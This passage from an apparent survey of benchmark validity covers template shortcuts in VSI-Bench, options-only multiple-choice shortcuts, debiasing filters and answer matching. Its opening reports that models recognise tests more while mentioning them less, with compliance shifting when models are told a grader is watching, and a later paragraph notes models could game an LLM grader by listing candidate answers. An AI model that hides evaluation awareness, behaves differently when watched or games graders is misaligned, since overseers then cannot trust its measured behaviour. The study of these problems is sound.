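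Models can become better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5 percent of test situations, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. The rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

A model that seems to recognise a test may only be recognising its layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a detector on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in the usual way, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. She then rewrote ordinary requests in the format of benchmark questions, and the detector classed 94.5 percent of them as tests. It recognised none of the test items written as casual conversation. After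 training on examples that varied layout and purpose separately, the detector misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests and recognised all the casual test items. This last result is less secure, because those items all came from one collection of dialogues, whose style the detector may have learned.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same weakness when they asked 37 open models to say whether a conversation was a test. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Two models that had done fairly well fell to chance once layout no longer revealed the answer. Telling models that a grader would assess their response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. The drop therefore can't simply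 come from believing they were in a test.

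## VSI-Bench: what a model learns from question templates alone

Devbunova's detector mistook ordinary requests for tests because of their layout. The template used to write a question can reveal the right answer, which layout alone doesn't. The most direct measurements of this come from VSI-Bench, which tests how well models understand the space shown in a video, not how well they judge or recommend. A program generated most of its questions from a few templates, so a model can train on thousands of similar questions and learn what the answers tend to be.

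### Templates filled from measured rooms

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, collected 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos came with three-dimensional scans and labels for the objects, so a program could fill in templates such as "How many chair(s) are in this room?" and calculate the answers. The program produced seven of the eight kinds of question, including those about sizes, distances and directions. People wrote the eighth, which asks for a route through the room. The benchmark has 5,130 questions.

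Some questions are multiple choice. The others ask for a number and give partial credit for a near miss:

score = (1/10) Σ 1[|answer − truth| / truth < 1 − θ], with θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

An estimate that is 12 percent too high passes eight of the ten thresholds and scores 0.8.

In the counting questions, 53 percent of the answers are "2", partly because the rules excluded objects that appear only once. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which presents a rebuilt version of the benchmark, a model that always answered "2" would score 62 percent on counting. The score is higher than 53 percent because "2" still earns partial credit of 0.4 when the right count is 3.

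Object sizes are predictable too. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3.4. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model, to predict sizes from the question's wording and the answers to other questions in the test. It scored 61.4 percent without video, almost entirely by giving each object the typical size for its category. GPT-5.2 scored 64.6 percent on the size questions with the video. Ceiling lights were much harder for the random forest because their sizes vary widely, with an average of 71.8 centimetres and a standard deviation of 55.8.

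CV-Bench, a similar test with still images, also has patterns in its answers. In its questions about which of two objects is closer, Brown and colleagues found that books were the right answer 60 of the 64 times they appeared, while a bookcase was never right in 42 appearances.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models could answer the questions without the video. On average, six strong models generally did worse this way than if they had always given the most common answer, except on object size. Yang and colleagues concluded that the video was essential, although they noticed that LongVILA-8B scored 47.5 percent on counting by often answering "2". Their test covered only what models could already do, so it did not measure what they could learn from more questions of the same kind.

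### The test-set stress test

To measure what a model could learn, Brown and colleagues use the test's own questions:

1. They split the questions at random into five parts.
2. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and right answers in four parts, leaving out the videos or images.
3. The model answers the questions in the fifth part.
4. They rotate the parts, starting again with an untrained model each time, until they have an answer to every question from a model that did not train on it.
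5. They subtract the untrained model's score.

This is a partial-input test like the hypothesis-only experiments of 2018, but it withholds the video or image. The subtraction separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the gold option.

| Score without images or video (%) | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Gain (points) |
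| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores. The two large gains are on the benchmarks built from templates. VideoMME is a general test of video understanding, and MMMU consists of image-based questions on academic subjects, written without templates.

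MMStar is a control because its builders had already removed questions that LLMs could answer without the image. Before training, the model's score on MMStar was close to its 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so in an ordinary test without images, the two would look equally hard to answer from text alone. Training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

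On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on four fifths of the questions. If the wording or the pattern of answers gave many of them away, that training should have helped. GPT-4o's success therefore more likely came from knowing the subjects. The LLaVA-OneVision models support this explanation, because their scores without images rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

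This evidence doesn't show whether GPT-4o used knowledge of a subject or remembered the actual questions, which might have been in its training data. A stronger model might also have found patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. Qwen2-7B's exact gain on MMMU depends on the scoring method, and was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. The gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different splits.

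Several questions in VSI-Bench can concern the same room, so a model might learn about that room from one question and use that to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part of the data, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Most of what the model learned must therefore apply across rooms.

The main limit of the stress test is that its text-only model trains on correct answers, which a model under evaluation never sees. The 42.7 percent score therefore measures how well a model can learn to predict answers from the questions alone, not how much any real model exploits those patterns. The test can also miss patterns that involve the video, for the reason Feng and colleagues demonstrated with their pairs of code words.

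### Ten thousand questions about other rooms

A model can learn a test's regularities without seeing its answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms outside the test, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the larger gain is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

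After this training, the model scored 44.7 percent without the video, close to the stress test's 42.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring rules differ, but it suggests that the stress test finds patterns a developer could accidentally teach a model by producing training data the same way as the benchmark.

These scores show that the model learned the patterns, but not that it relies on them when it has the video. It could count the chairs in the video and answer "2" only when there is no video. LLaVA-Video-7B, Qwen2-7B and GPT-4o are also several generations old as of December 2026.

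### Counting objects that are not there

*ReVSI* comes closer to testing whether models rely on patterns in the questions. It removed every frame showing the object to be counted, so that the right answer was zero, and asked 997 counting questions about the edited videos. People always answered correctly, and GPT-5.2 did so 74.0 percent of the time. Six models specially trained on spatial questions scored between 0 and 8.1 percent.

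For two of these models, the results before and after the special training suggest where the problem came from.

| Counting (%) | Original VSI-Bench | Rebuilt version | Object removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8 | 36.9 | 55.8 |
| The same model trained as VST-7B | 72.0 | 35.4 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 48.5 | 29.9 | 47.7 |
| The same model trained as VLM3R-7B | 70.2 | 41.6 | 4.1 |

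VST-7B's counting score nearly doubled on the original benchmark but fell slightly on the rebuilt one. VLM3R-7B kept about half of its improvement. Both largely lost the ability to answer "none". *ReVSI* reports that most such models learn from data produced in the same way as VSI-Bench, where the answer to a counting question is never zero or one. A model can therefore learn that anything it is asked about appears at least twice.

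The questions about removed objects therefore provide good evidence that training on templates changes what models do with a video, but weaker evidence about ordinary questions, where the object is present and the model may count it properly. The difference in scores between the two versions of the benchmark also reflects more than shortcuts, because the rebuilt version corrects many labels and adds questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object. LLaVA-Video-7B scored much lower on the rebuilt version even before the special training.

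A model can also fall back on typical answers without special training for this benchmark. *ReVSI* tested models on object-size questions while showing them only black frames. InternVL3.5-8B scored 50.3 percent, compared with 65.0 percent on the real videos. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.7 percent on the black frames and 65.3 percent on the real videos. The two models perform about equally well on real videos, although InternVL3.5-8B is far more willing to guess. Guessing a dishwasher's usual size is often sensible, but the prompt asked for an answer based on the video.

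The regularities can reverse a comparison between models. On the original counting questions, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3 percent, while always answering "2" would score 62 percent. On the rebuilt questions, Gemini scored 60.1 percent and Qwen scored 46.9 percent.

Direction questions show a similar failure to transfer. VLM3R-7B answered 80.5 percent of them correctly on VSI-Bench but 49.5 percent on the rebuilt version. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.9 percent on the direction questions in All-Angles Bench, which shows scenes from several viewpoints. GPT-4o scored about 41 percent on direction questions in both VSI-Bench and All-Angles Bench. The tasks are not identical, so the change of format may explain part of VLM3R-7B's drop, but a broad improvement in spatial reasoning should have transferred better.

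### Pruning the exploitable questions

One remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without the video. The best-known forerunner is AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced while building a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and records how often they get each remaining item right:

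predictability of an item = correct predictions for it / all predictions for it

AFLite removes the most predictable items, trains new classifiers on what is left, and repeats. It cut SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the 2018 experiments, from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The accuracy of a strong model of the time fell from 92 to 62 percent.

Deleting easy items makes any test harder, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the removed items contained shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues therefore also trained models on a random subset the same size as the filtered data. They tested the models on sentence pairs in which shared wording wrongly suggests that one sentence follows from the other. On one type of pair, the model trained on the filtered data scored 46.3 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for the random subset and 28.2 percent for the full data. This is better evidence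 that the filter removed misleading patterns, although the filtered data brought no advantage on some other tests.

AFLite's classifiers are usually given the whole item, so they can't distinguish an exploitable question from one that is simply easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the first round often removed more than half of a test, and that stronger filtering models tended to remove more. The pruning algorithm of Brown and colleagues keeps AFLite's loop but scores each question with a model that has no access to the image or video. It removes the highest-scoring batch, then retrains the model and rescores the remaining questions, because each removal changes the pattern of answers. If many questions whose answer is two are removed, for example, another number may become the best guess. The algorithm stops when it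 reaches a set number of removals or when no remaining question scores above a threshold.

The researchers made the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters they wrote by hand for each kind of question, not with this algorithm. These used statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54 percent of the benchmark.

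| LLaVA-Video-7B's score (%) | With video | Without video | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

For the fine-tuned model, filtering widened the gap between the scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54 percent of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from which questions were removed. A model can still learn to answer some of the remaining questions without video. On the debiased version, fine-tuning raised the score without video by 11.7 points, about two thirds of the 17.4-point gain with video.

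The gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models tested, which already had the highest scores without video. It hardly changed for the untrained LLaVA-Video-7B. This makes sense if the filters mainly remove an advantage that only some models had acquired.

At the same rate of removal, the automatic algorithm produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points when it pruned each kind of question separately, which is better than random removal but worse than the hand-written filters. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn, pruning 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range that random removal produced. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the same model's gap hardly changed on the debiased VSI-Bench either.

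Pruning reduced coverage of some question types much more than others. The filters removed 85.7 percent of the questions that ask whether an object is to the left, to the right or behind, leaving 54, but only 2.3 percent of those that ask just about left or right. Brown and colleagues therefore present the debiased set as a separate test rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not repeat the stress test on it, so the filters may have created new regularities that went undetected.

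The choice of questions to remove also depends heavily on the model that selects them. When Qwen2-7B and the random forest each picked 200 questions to remove, only about 19 were the same. Their ranking methods differed, since Qwen's subtracted the model's prior knowledge and the forest's did not, but the small overlap still makes it hard to treat any one pruned set as the clean version.

Rebuilding the questions avoids some of this loss. *ReVSI* dropped objects of nearly fixed size, such as beds and toilets, brought back objects that appear once, and added new kinds of question. This lowered the score for always giving the most common count from 62.1 to 52.2 percent, and the equivalent score for object sizes from 29.9 to 17.4 percent. But the equivalent score for distances rose from 32.0 to 40.1 percent, so rebalanced questions need checking too. The rebuilding also required a great deal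 of manual labelling by experts.

Newer models score close to 79 percent on VSI-Bench, the score people achieved on a sample of its questions. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 percent for a model with a four-billion-parameter core. The debiased version can help show whether such gains are real, but a small drop in score on it is not enough to establish this. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) interprets a drop of 6.3 points, from 62.7 to 56.4 percent, as a sign of genuine spatial understanding. That drop is hard to interpret without that model's score with no video, because LLaVA-Video-7B dropped 5.4 points before it was trained on the templates and 8.4 points afterwards.

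*SpatialDuet* (2026) makes a more useful comparison between its new system and Cambrian-S-3B, an existing model that specialises in spatial questions. The new system scored 6.87 points higher on the original test questions and led by a similar margin on 1,160 questions from the debiased version. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from the regularities that the filters removed.

### Missing evidence in fact-checking

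Templates can also teach a model the wrong meaning of a label. Qiu and colleagues' placeholder items taught models to answer "not enough information" only when the evidence was missing. They also tested four more realistic ways to build such items. Pairing a claim with an unrelated passage and taking sentences from predictable places in a document are both easy to spot. The other two methods keep the evidence relevant. One uses a keyword search to find a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it, and the other takes a passage from a paper cited for the claim but leaves out the sentences that would settle it.

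The versions of their test had the same numbers of supported, refuted and inconclusive claims, and differed only in the evidence for the inconclusive ones. The table shows how often DeBERTa, a small, old language model, recognised relevant but inconclusive evidence that people had checked.

| Inconclusive items used in training | Recognised (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Placeholders | 0.0 |
| Sentences from predictable places | 0.0 |
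| Unrelated passages | 21.6 |
| Passages from cited papers | 67.9 |
| Passages found by keyword | 69.1 |
| Mix of the three easy kinds | 17.8 |
| Mix of the two relevant kinds | 77.0 |
| Mix of all five | 91.5 |

A model trained on unrelated passages can learn to detect a change of topic, which doesn't help when the topic matches. After training on sentences from predictable places, DeBERTa labeled 90.7 percent of the inconclusive items "supported". The easy items caused no visible harm when the training data also contained relevant ones.

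After placeholder training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 1.1 percent of the checked examples as "not enough information", down from 96.3 percent. The earlier figure was high partly because the model chose that label too often. Similarly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could often tell that an object was absent until it trained on questions where that was never the answer. After training on all five kinds of evidence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 85.6 percent of the examples, chose the label about as often as it should, and became better at identifying refuted claims.

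Relevant items take more work to build, because a passage chosen as inconclusive may support or refute the claim. Two people checked 250 such passages and found that 10.8 percent did. Qiu and colleagues recommend labelling every item with the method that produced it and reporting a separate score for each method. Their own checked test set has only 54 examples, all from one collection of scientific claims. That is enough to reveal differences as large as these but too few to rank the kinds of inconclusive evidence by difficulty.

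## Multiple-choice tests that can be answered without the question

The stress test on VSI-Bench hid the video and kept the question. A stricter partial-input test hides the question too and shows only the options. A model that still beats chance is using information in the options. It may have learned which statements are true, or how distractors tend to differ from right answers.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

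Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish answering freely from answering multiple-choice questions. A question has a set of correct answers, and a model that answers freely must produce one of them. In multiple choice, the model receives one correct answer and some wrong ones, and only has to tell them apart. A model that can check single answers can always do this by checking each option in turn. But a model that can pick the best of four options may not be able to check a single answer, because picking relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right.

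Some items in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with up to ten options, have a gold option that stands out from the others. One item asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The gold option is "0", because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. The other nine options all have units, such as "2.3 J/K", so someone who has never heard of entropy could pick out the gold option. In another item, about bacterial cells, the gold option lists six cell parts while most others list three.

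Gemma 3 27B got the nitrogen question wrong in both formats. Without the options, it calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the gain of the gas alone. With them, it did the same calculation and chose the closest figure, 3.2 J/K, rather than exploiting the missing unit.

### Training on the options alone

To measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the option marked correct without seeing the question. When a benchmark had training items, they trained the model on those. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test items and scored it on the other half.

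The benchmarks have different numbers of options, so the last column of the table puts the results on a common scale. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Options only, after fine-tuning (%) | Chance | Accuracy | Share known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
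| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU consists largely of questions from human exams, with four options each. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, raising the number of options to ten. Accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. This accuracy reached 61 percent on a remake of MMLU in which an LLM wrote both the questions and all the options. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was built with explicit measures against such shortcuts. Compared with GPQA, accuracy from the options alone was much higher relative to chance on SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from LLMs to cover more subjects.

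These benchmarks also differ in their questions and in how many items were available for training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of machine-written distractors. HaluEval provides more direct evidence that LLMs write distractors with recognisable flaws. It asks models to tell accurate answers from invented ones, which were written by an LLM. The invented answers average 11.2 words, and the accurate ones average 2.3. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its items from HaluEval and has the same problem.

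Machine-written distractors can also be right by accident. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to look for common flaws in test items. Between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 percent. In one MMLU-Pro item about how an atomic number changes, the listed answer is "zero", but "does not change" counts as wrong.

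### Repairing TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its builders wrote several right and wrong answers to each question to help grade free-form answers, and many of these were paraphrases of each other. The original multiple-choice version combined one right answer with four or five wrong ones. If three options are paraphrases of each other, none of them can be the only right answer, so an option that differs from them is more likely to be right. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden. A working version got about two thirds right.

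The builders responded in January 2025 with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which keeps one right and one wrong answer per question. They chose the wrong answers by hand and matched them to the right ones in length and format where they could. They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old version, because scores on the two versions were closely correlated and nearly all models did better on the new one. A model that looked for the odd one out should have done better with the old version's extra options. The correlation is reasonable evidence. The higher scores are weaker evidence, because cutting five or six options to two raises the expected score from guessing to 50 percent, so a model could have exploited the paraphrases in the old version and still scored higher on the new one.

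The two-option version, on which Qwen3-4B reached 83 percent, has a different problem. Namjoo and colleagues told right answers from wrong ones 68.9 percent of the time using six surface features and no language model. Most of that came from negation. According to the web page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25 percent of the right answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the wrong ones. This is partly unavoidable, since the right answer to a question about a misconception often begins with "No".

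Namjoo and colleagues cleaned the set by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the classifier's rule, then retraining the classifier. Afterwards, they put back any pair that did little harm. This left 476 of 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2 percent.

They also compared the effects of training on the original and cleaned sets. They had an LLM write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of a true one. Of nine classifiers built on language models, five did significantly better on these pairs when trained on the cleaned set than on the original. The accuracy of the one built on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7 to 45.0 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It therefore still used part of the misleading rule, even though the six features could barely separate the true and false answers in the cleaned set.

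### Repairing HellaSwag

*HellaSwag* (2019) describes the start of a scene and asks how it continues. One ending is real, and a program generated the other three. In a sample item, a bearded man talks to a camera. In the real ending, he picks up a razor and starts shaving, while in the generated ones he eats on a ladder or scrubs the floor with the help of a washer and dryer. A reader can often spot the real ending without reading the scene. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that this undermines HellaSwag as a test of common sense, and notes that it still appears in reports on fairly recent models such as OLMo 3.

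Prompted models had scored up to 70 percent without seeing the scene. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce this and other faults, and prompted models do worse on it than on HellaSwag when they see only the endings. But after fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag. The cleaning had removed patterns that a model could use without training but left others that it could learn. It may have made those remaining patterns more regular. BenchMarker's judges found fewer items in GoldenSwag with obvious differences in length, but more in which the ending didn't fit the grammar of the opening (79 percent, compared with 68 percent in HellaSwag).

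### Filtering with one model and testing with another

A filter can also fail when a stronger model takes the test. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each item eight times in random order, without the question, and removed the items it got right five times or more. That left 8,128 items. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4 percent on these, below the 25 percent expected by chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 percent.

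Part of any such score can come from a preference for one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent, apparently above chance, but it answered "A" on 92 percent of items, and A was right on 29 percent. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score from its habits alone:

expected score = Σ (share of the model's answers at position j) × (share of gold options at position j)

This gives Llama an expected score of 28.7 percent, almost all of its actual score. GPT-5.6 exceeded its expected score by 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0. Of the 18 models that were not used in the filtering, 14 scored within about three points of their expected scores.

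The strong models seem to have recognised which option stated the law correctly. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The gold option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor says "various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the civil code, so a model that has learned the code can choose it without seeing the question. Memory of the exam, which had been public since July 2024, is a less likely explanation. When Ovcharov hid a distractor and prompted Gemini to supply it, the model reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6 percent of cases, but its accuracy from the options alone was no higher on those items.

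Rewriting the distractors overcorrected the problem. Accuracy from the options alone fell to 16.8 percent, low enough that a model could do better by avoiding whichever option looks right. The legal benchmark LEXam did not have this problem, because its options are combinations like "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question.

### Whether models use what they could learn

As with VSI-Bench, the fine-tuning results don't show that models rely on these patterns in an ordinary test. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent when Chandak and colleagues gave it only MMLU-Pro's options, compared with 41 percent after fine-tuning. On the common scale, those scores are 14 and 34 percent, and some of the 14 percent may reflect knowledge of the subject.

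Even the 23 percent comes from a model that saw only the answer options. When it can also see the question, it may work out the answer and ignore how the options look, as Gemma did with the nitrogen question. Chandak and colleagues accept that models need not use such shortcuts when they see the whole item. Their main objection to multiple choice is that it measures a different task.

BenchMarker gives some evidence about the effect on ordinary scores. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the options for each item, then chose an answer and guessed the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the gold option without guessing a question equivalent to the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83 percent of items correctly, but only 6 percent counted as having a shortcut.

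If models relied on shortcuts in ordinary tests, they should score higher on the items that have them. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73 percent on items with shortcuts and 77 percent on the rest. The difference varied by benchmark, with shortcut items easier in SuperGPQA (53 against 47 percent) and harder in TruthfulQA (60 against 78). Removing all items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models.

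This is decent evidence that shortcuts don't distort comparisons between these models, but the classification of TruthfulQA items is doubtful. Many of the answers restate the question, so a model can easily reconstruct the question and still choose an answer because it begins with "No". BenchMarker would count that item as free of shortcuts. Items with shortcuts may also be harder for other reasons, which would hide any advantage the shortcuts give.

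A newer method lets the model see the question but changes the options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take several questions about the same passage and put all their options in one list, from which the model must assign an answer to each question. This should not lower the score of a model that recognises the right answers, but a model that relies on ruling out a few weak distractors now faces many plausible alternatives. All the models answered without extended reasoning.

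| Accuracy (%), separate → pooled options | Reading passages (QuALITY) | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 → 92.3 | 89.8 → 88.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 → 74.6 | 72.5 → 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 → 69.0 | 56.1 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 → 46.7 | 42.6 → 25.0 |

The longer list did not cause the losses on the reading passages. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every text model did at least as well as with separate options. Elimination therefore contributed little to the strongest model's score and a good deal to the weaker models' scores. Pooling doesn't remove every shortcut, because a model that could recognise right answers by their style would still only have to match five of them to five questions.

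### Guessing the missing question

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues consider it harmless for a model to guess the hidden question correctly, because of an earlier study of how models reason without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 items each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC when it saw only the options. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Longer reasoning barely raised the options-only scores.

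They then read 180 reasoning texts on ARC, split evenly across three models, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones. They repeated the analysis on MMLU. Some texts relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or tried to infer the missing question. Relying on superficial cues was associated with wrong answers on ARC, but not clearly on MMLU.

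| Guessed questions that matched the real one (%) | Model chose the gold option | Model chose a distractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 83 | 9 |
| MMLU | 77 | 13 |

These percentages cover only the texts in which a model guessed a question, not all the right answers. The most natural explanation is that the models worked out the question and then answered it, but they may instead have chosen an option first and guessed the question from it. A model that had already chosen the right option, for whatever reason, would have a better clue to the question than one that had chosen a wrong option. Memorization is also possible, although no guess reproduced the original wording.

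The explanations could also leave out the real cause, as the LLM judges' did when a date label swayed them. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked for this by altering the options of 42 items, for example duplicating the right answer. The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. This makes their explanations more credible, but a duplicated option is much easier to notice than a slight difference in style. The researchers themselves call the explanations "soft evidence".

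Whether this is cheating or skill depends on what the model used to choose its answer. Ruling out an option because the civil code says "minor" and not "various" takes legal knowledge, and a student who did so would deserve some credit. Spotting the only option without a unit requires no chemistry. Working out the question from the options is harder to classify, since it takes reasoning that the exam wasn't meant to test. In all these cases, the score can overstate how well the model would do without a list of options. An options-only score doesn't show which method the model used, so a high score is a reason to inspect the items but not proof that they are faulty.

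Inspecting an item can also show how to fix it. In one ARC item, test-takers choose whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer without the question because the engine was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

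### Comparing a free answer with a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In answer matching, the model under test receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. This is a form of the reference-guided grading that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. The grader doesn't need to solve the problem, so its task is easier than that of a judge without a reference.

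To compare grading methods, they used the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two graders would agree by chance, given how many answers each marks correct. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each grader marks half of the answers correct, they need to agree on 86 percent of all answers to score 0.72.

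| Method of grading Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model under test accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference answer graded better than a model hundreds of times larger without it. Under multiple choice, 85 percent of the disagreement came from questions that the model got right with options but wrong in its free answer. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, because the two answers come from separate attempts. Testing how often two free answers disagree would have shown how much.

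MATH questions have clear-cut answers, so the researchers also had people grade about 800 responses each to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. Recent models that compared answers with a reference agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference agreed with the humans less, mainly because they accepted wrong answers. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that suited free-form answers, models scored more than 20 points lower than with multiple choice, and several models changed rank. The models tested are several generations old as of December 2026, so the drop may be a different size for current ones.

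Answer matching didn't cost more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the grader. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options if their answer wasn't among them.

The method works only if a question has one correct answer and makes sense without its options, which rules out questions like "Which of these is true?". Keeping only the questions that meet both conditions removed more than half of the items and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The method also suits some tasks badly. If the task is to draw a network with a certain property, checking the property may be easy, but deciding whether the network is the same as a reference network can be very hard. Summaries and translations have too many good versions to compare against a single reference.

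A model could also learn to game the grader by listing several candidate answers. The grader is instructed to accept a response that contains more than the reference, including other possible correct answers, so the model might get credit for one of them. Chandak and colleagues did not test this or any other deliberate manipulation. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when an LLM grades it.

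Removing the answer options is of little use in benchmarks for LLM recommenders. A shopper might ask for the best of three kettles, and a benchmark without the options would test a different task. The same is true for judges that compare two answers. Benchmarks for both have to make sure that a model can't identify the right option from the options alone.

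## When related models write the data, take the test and judge it

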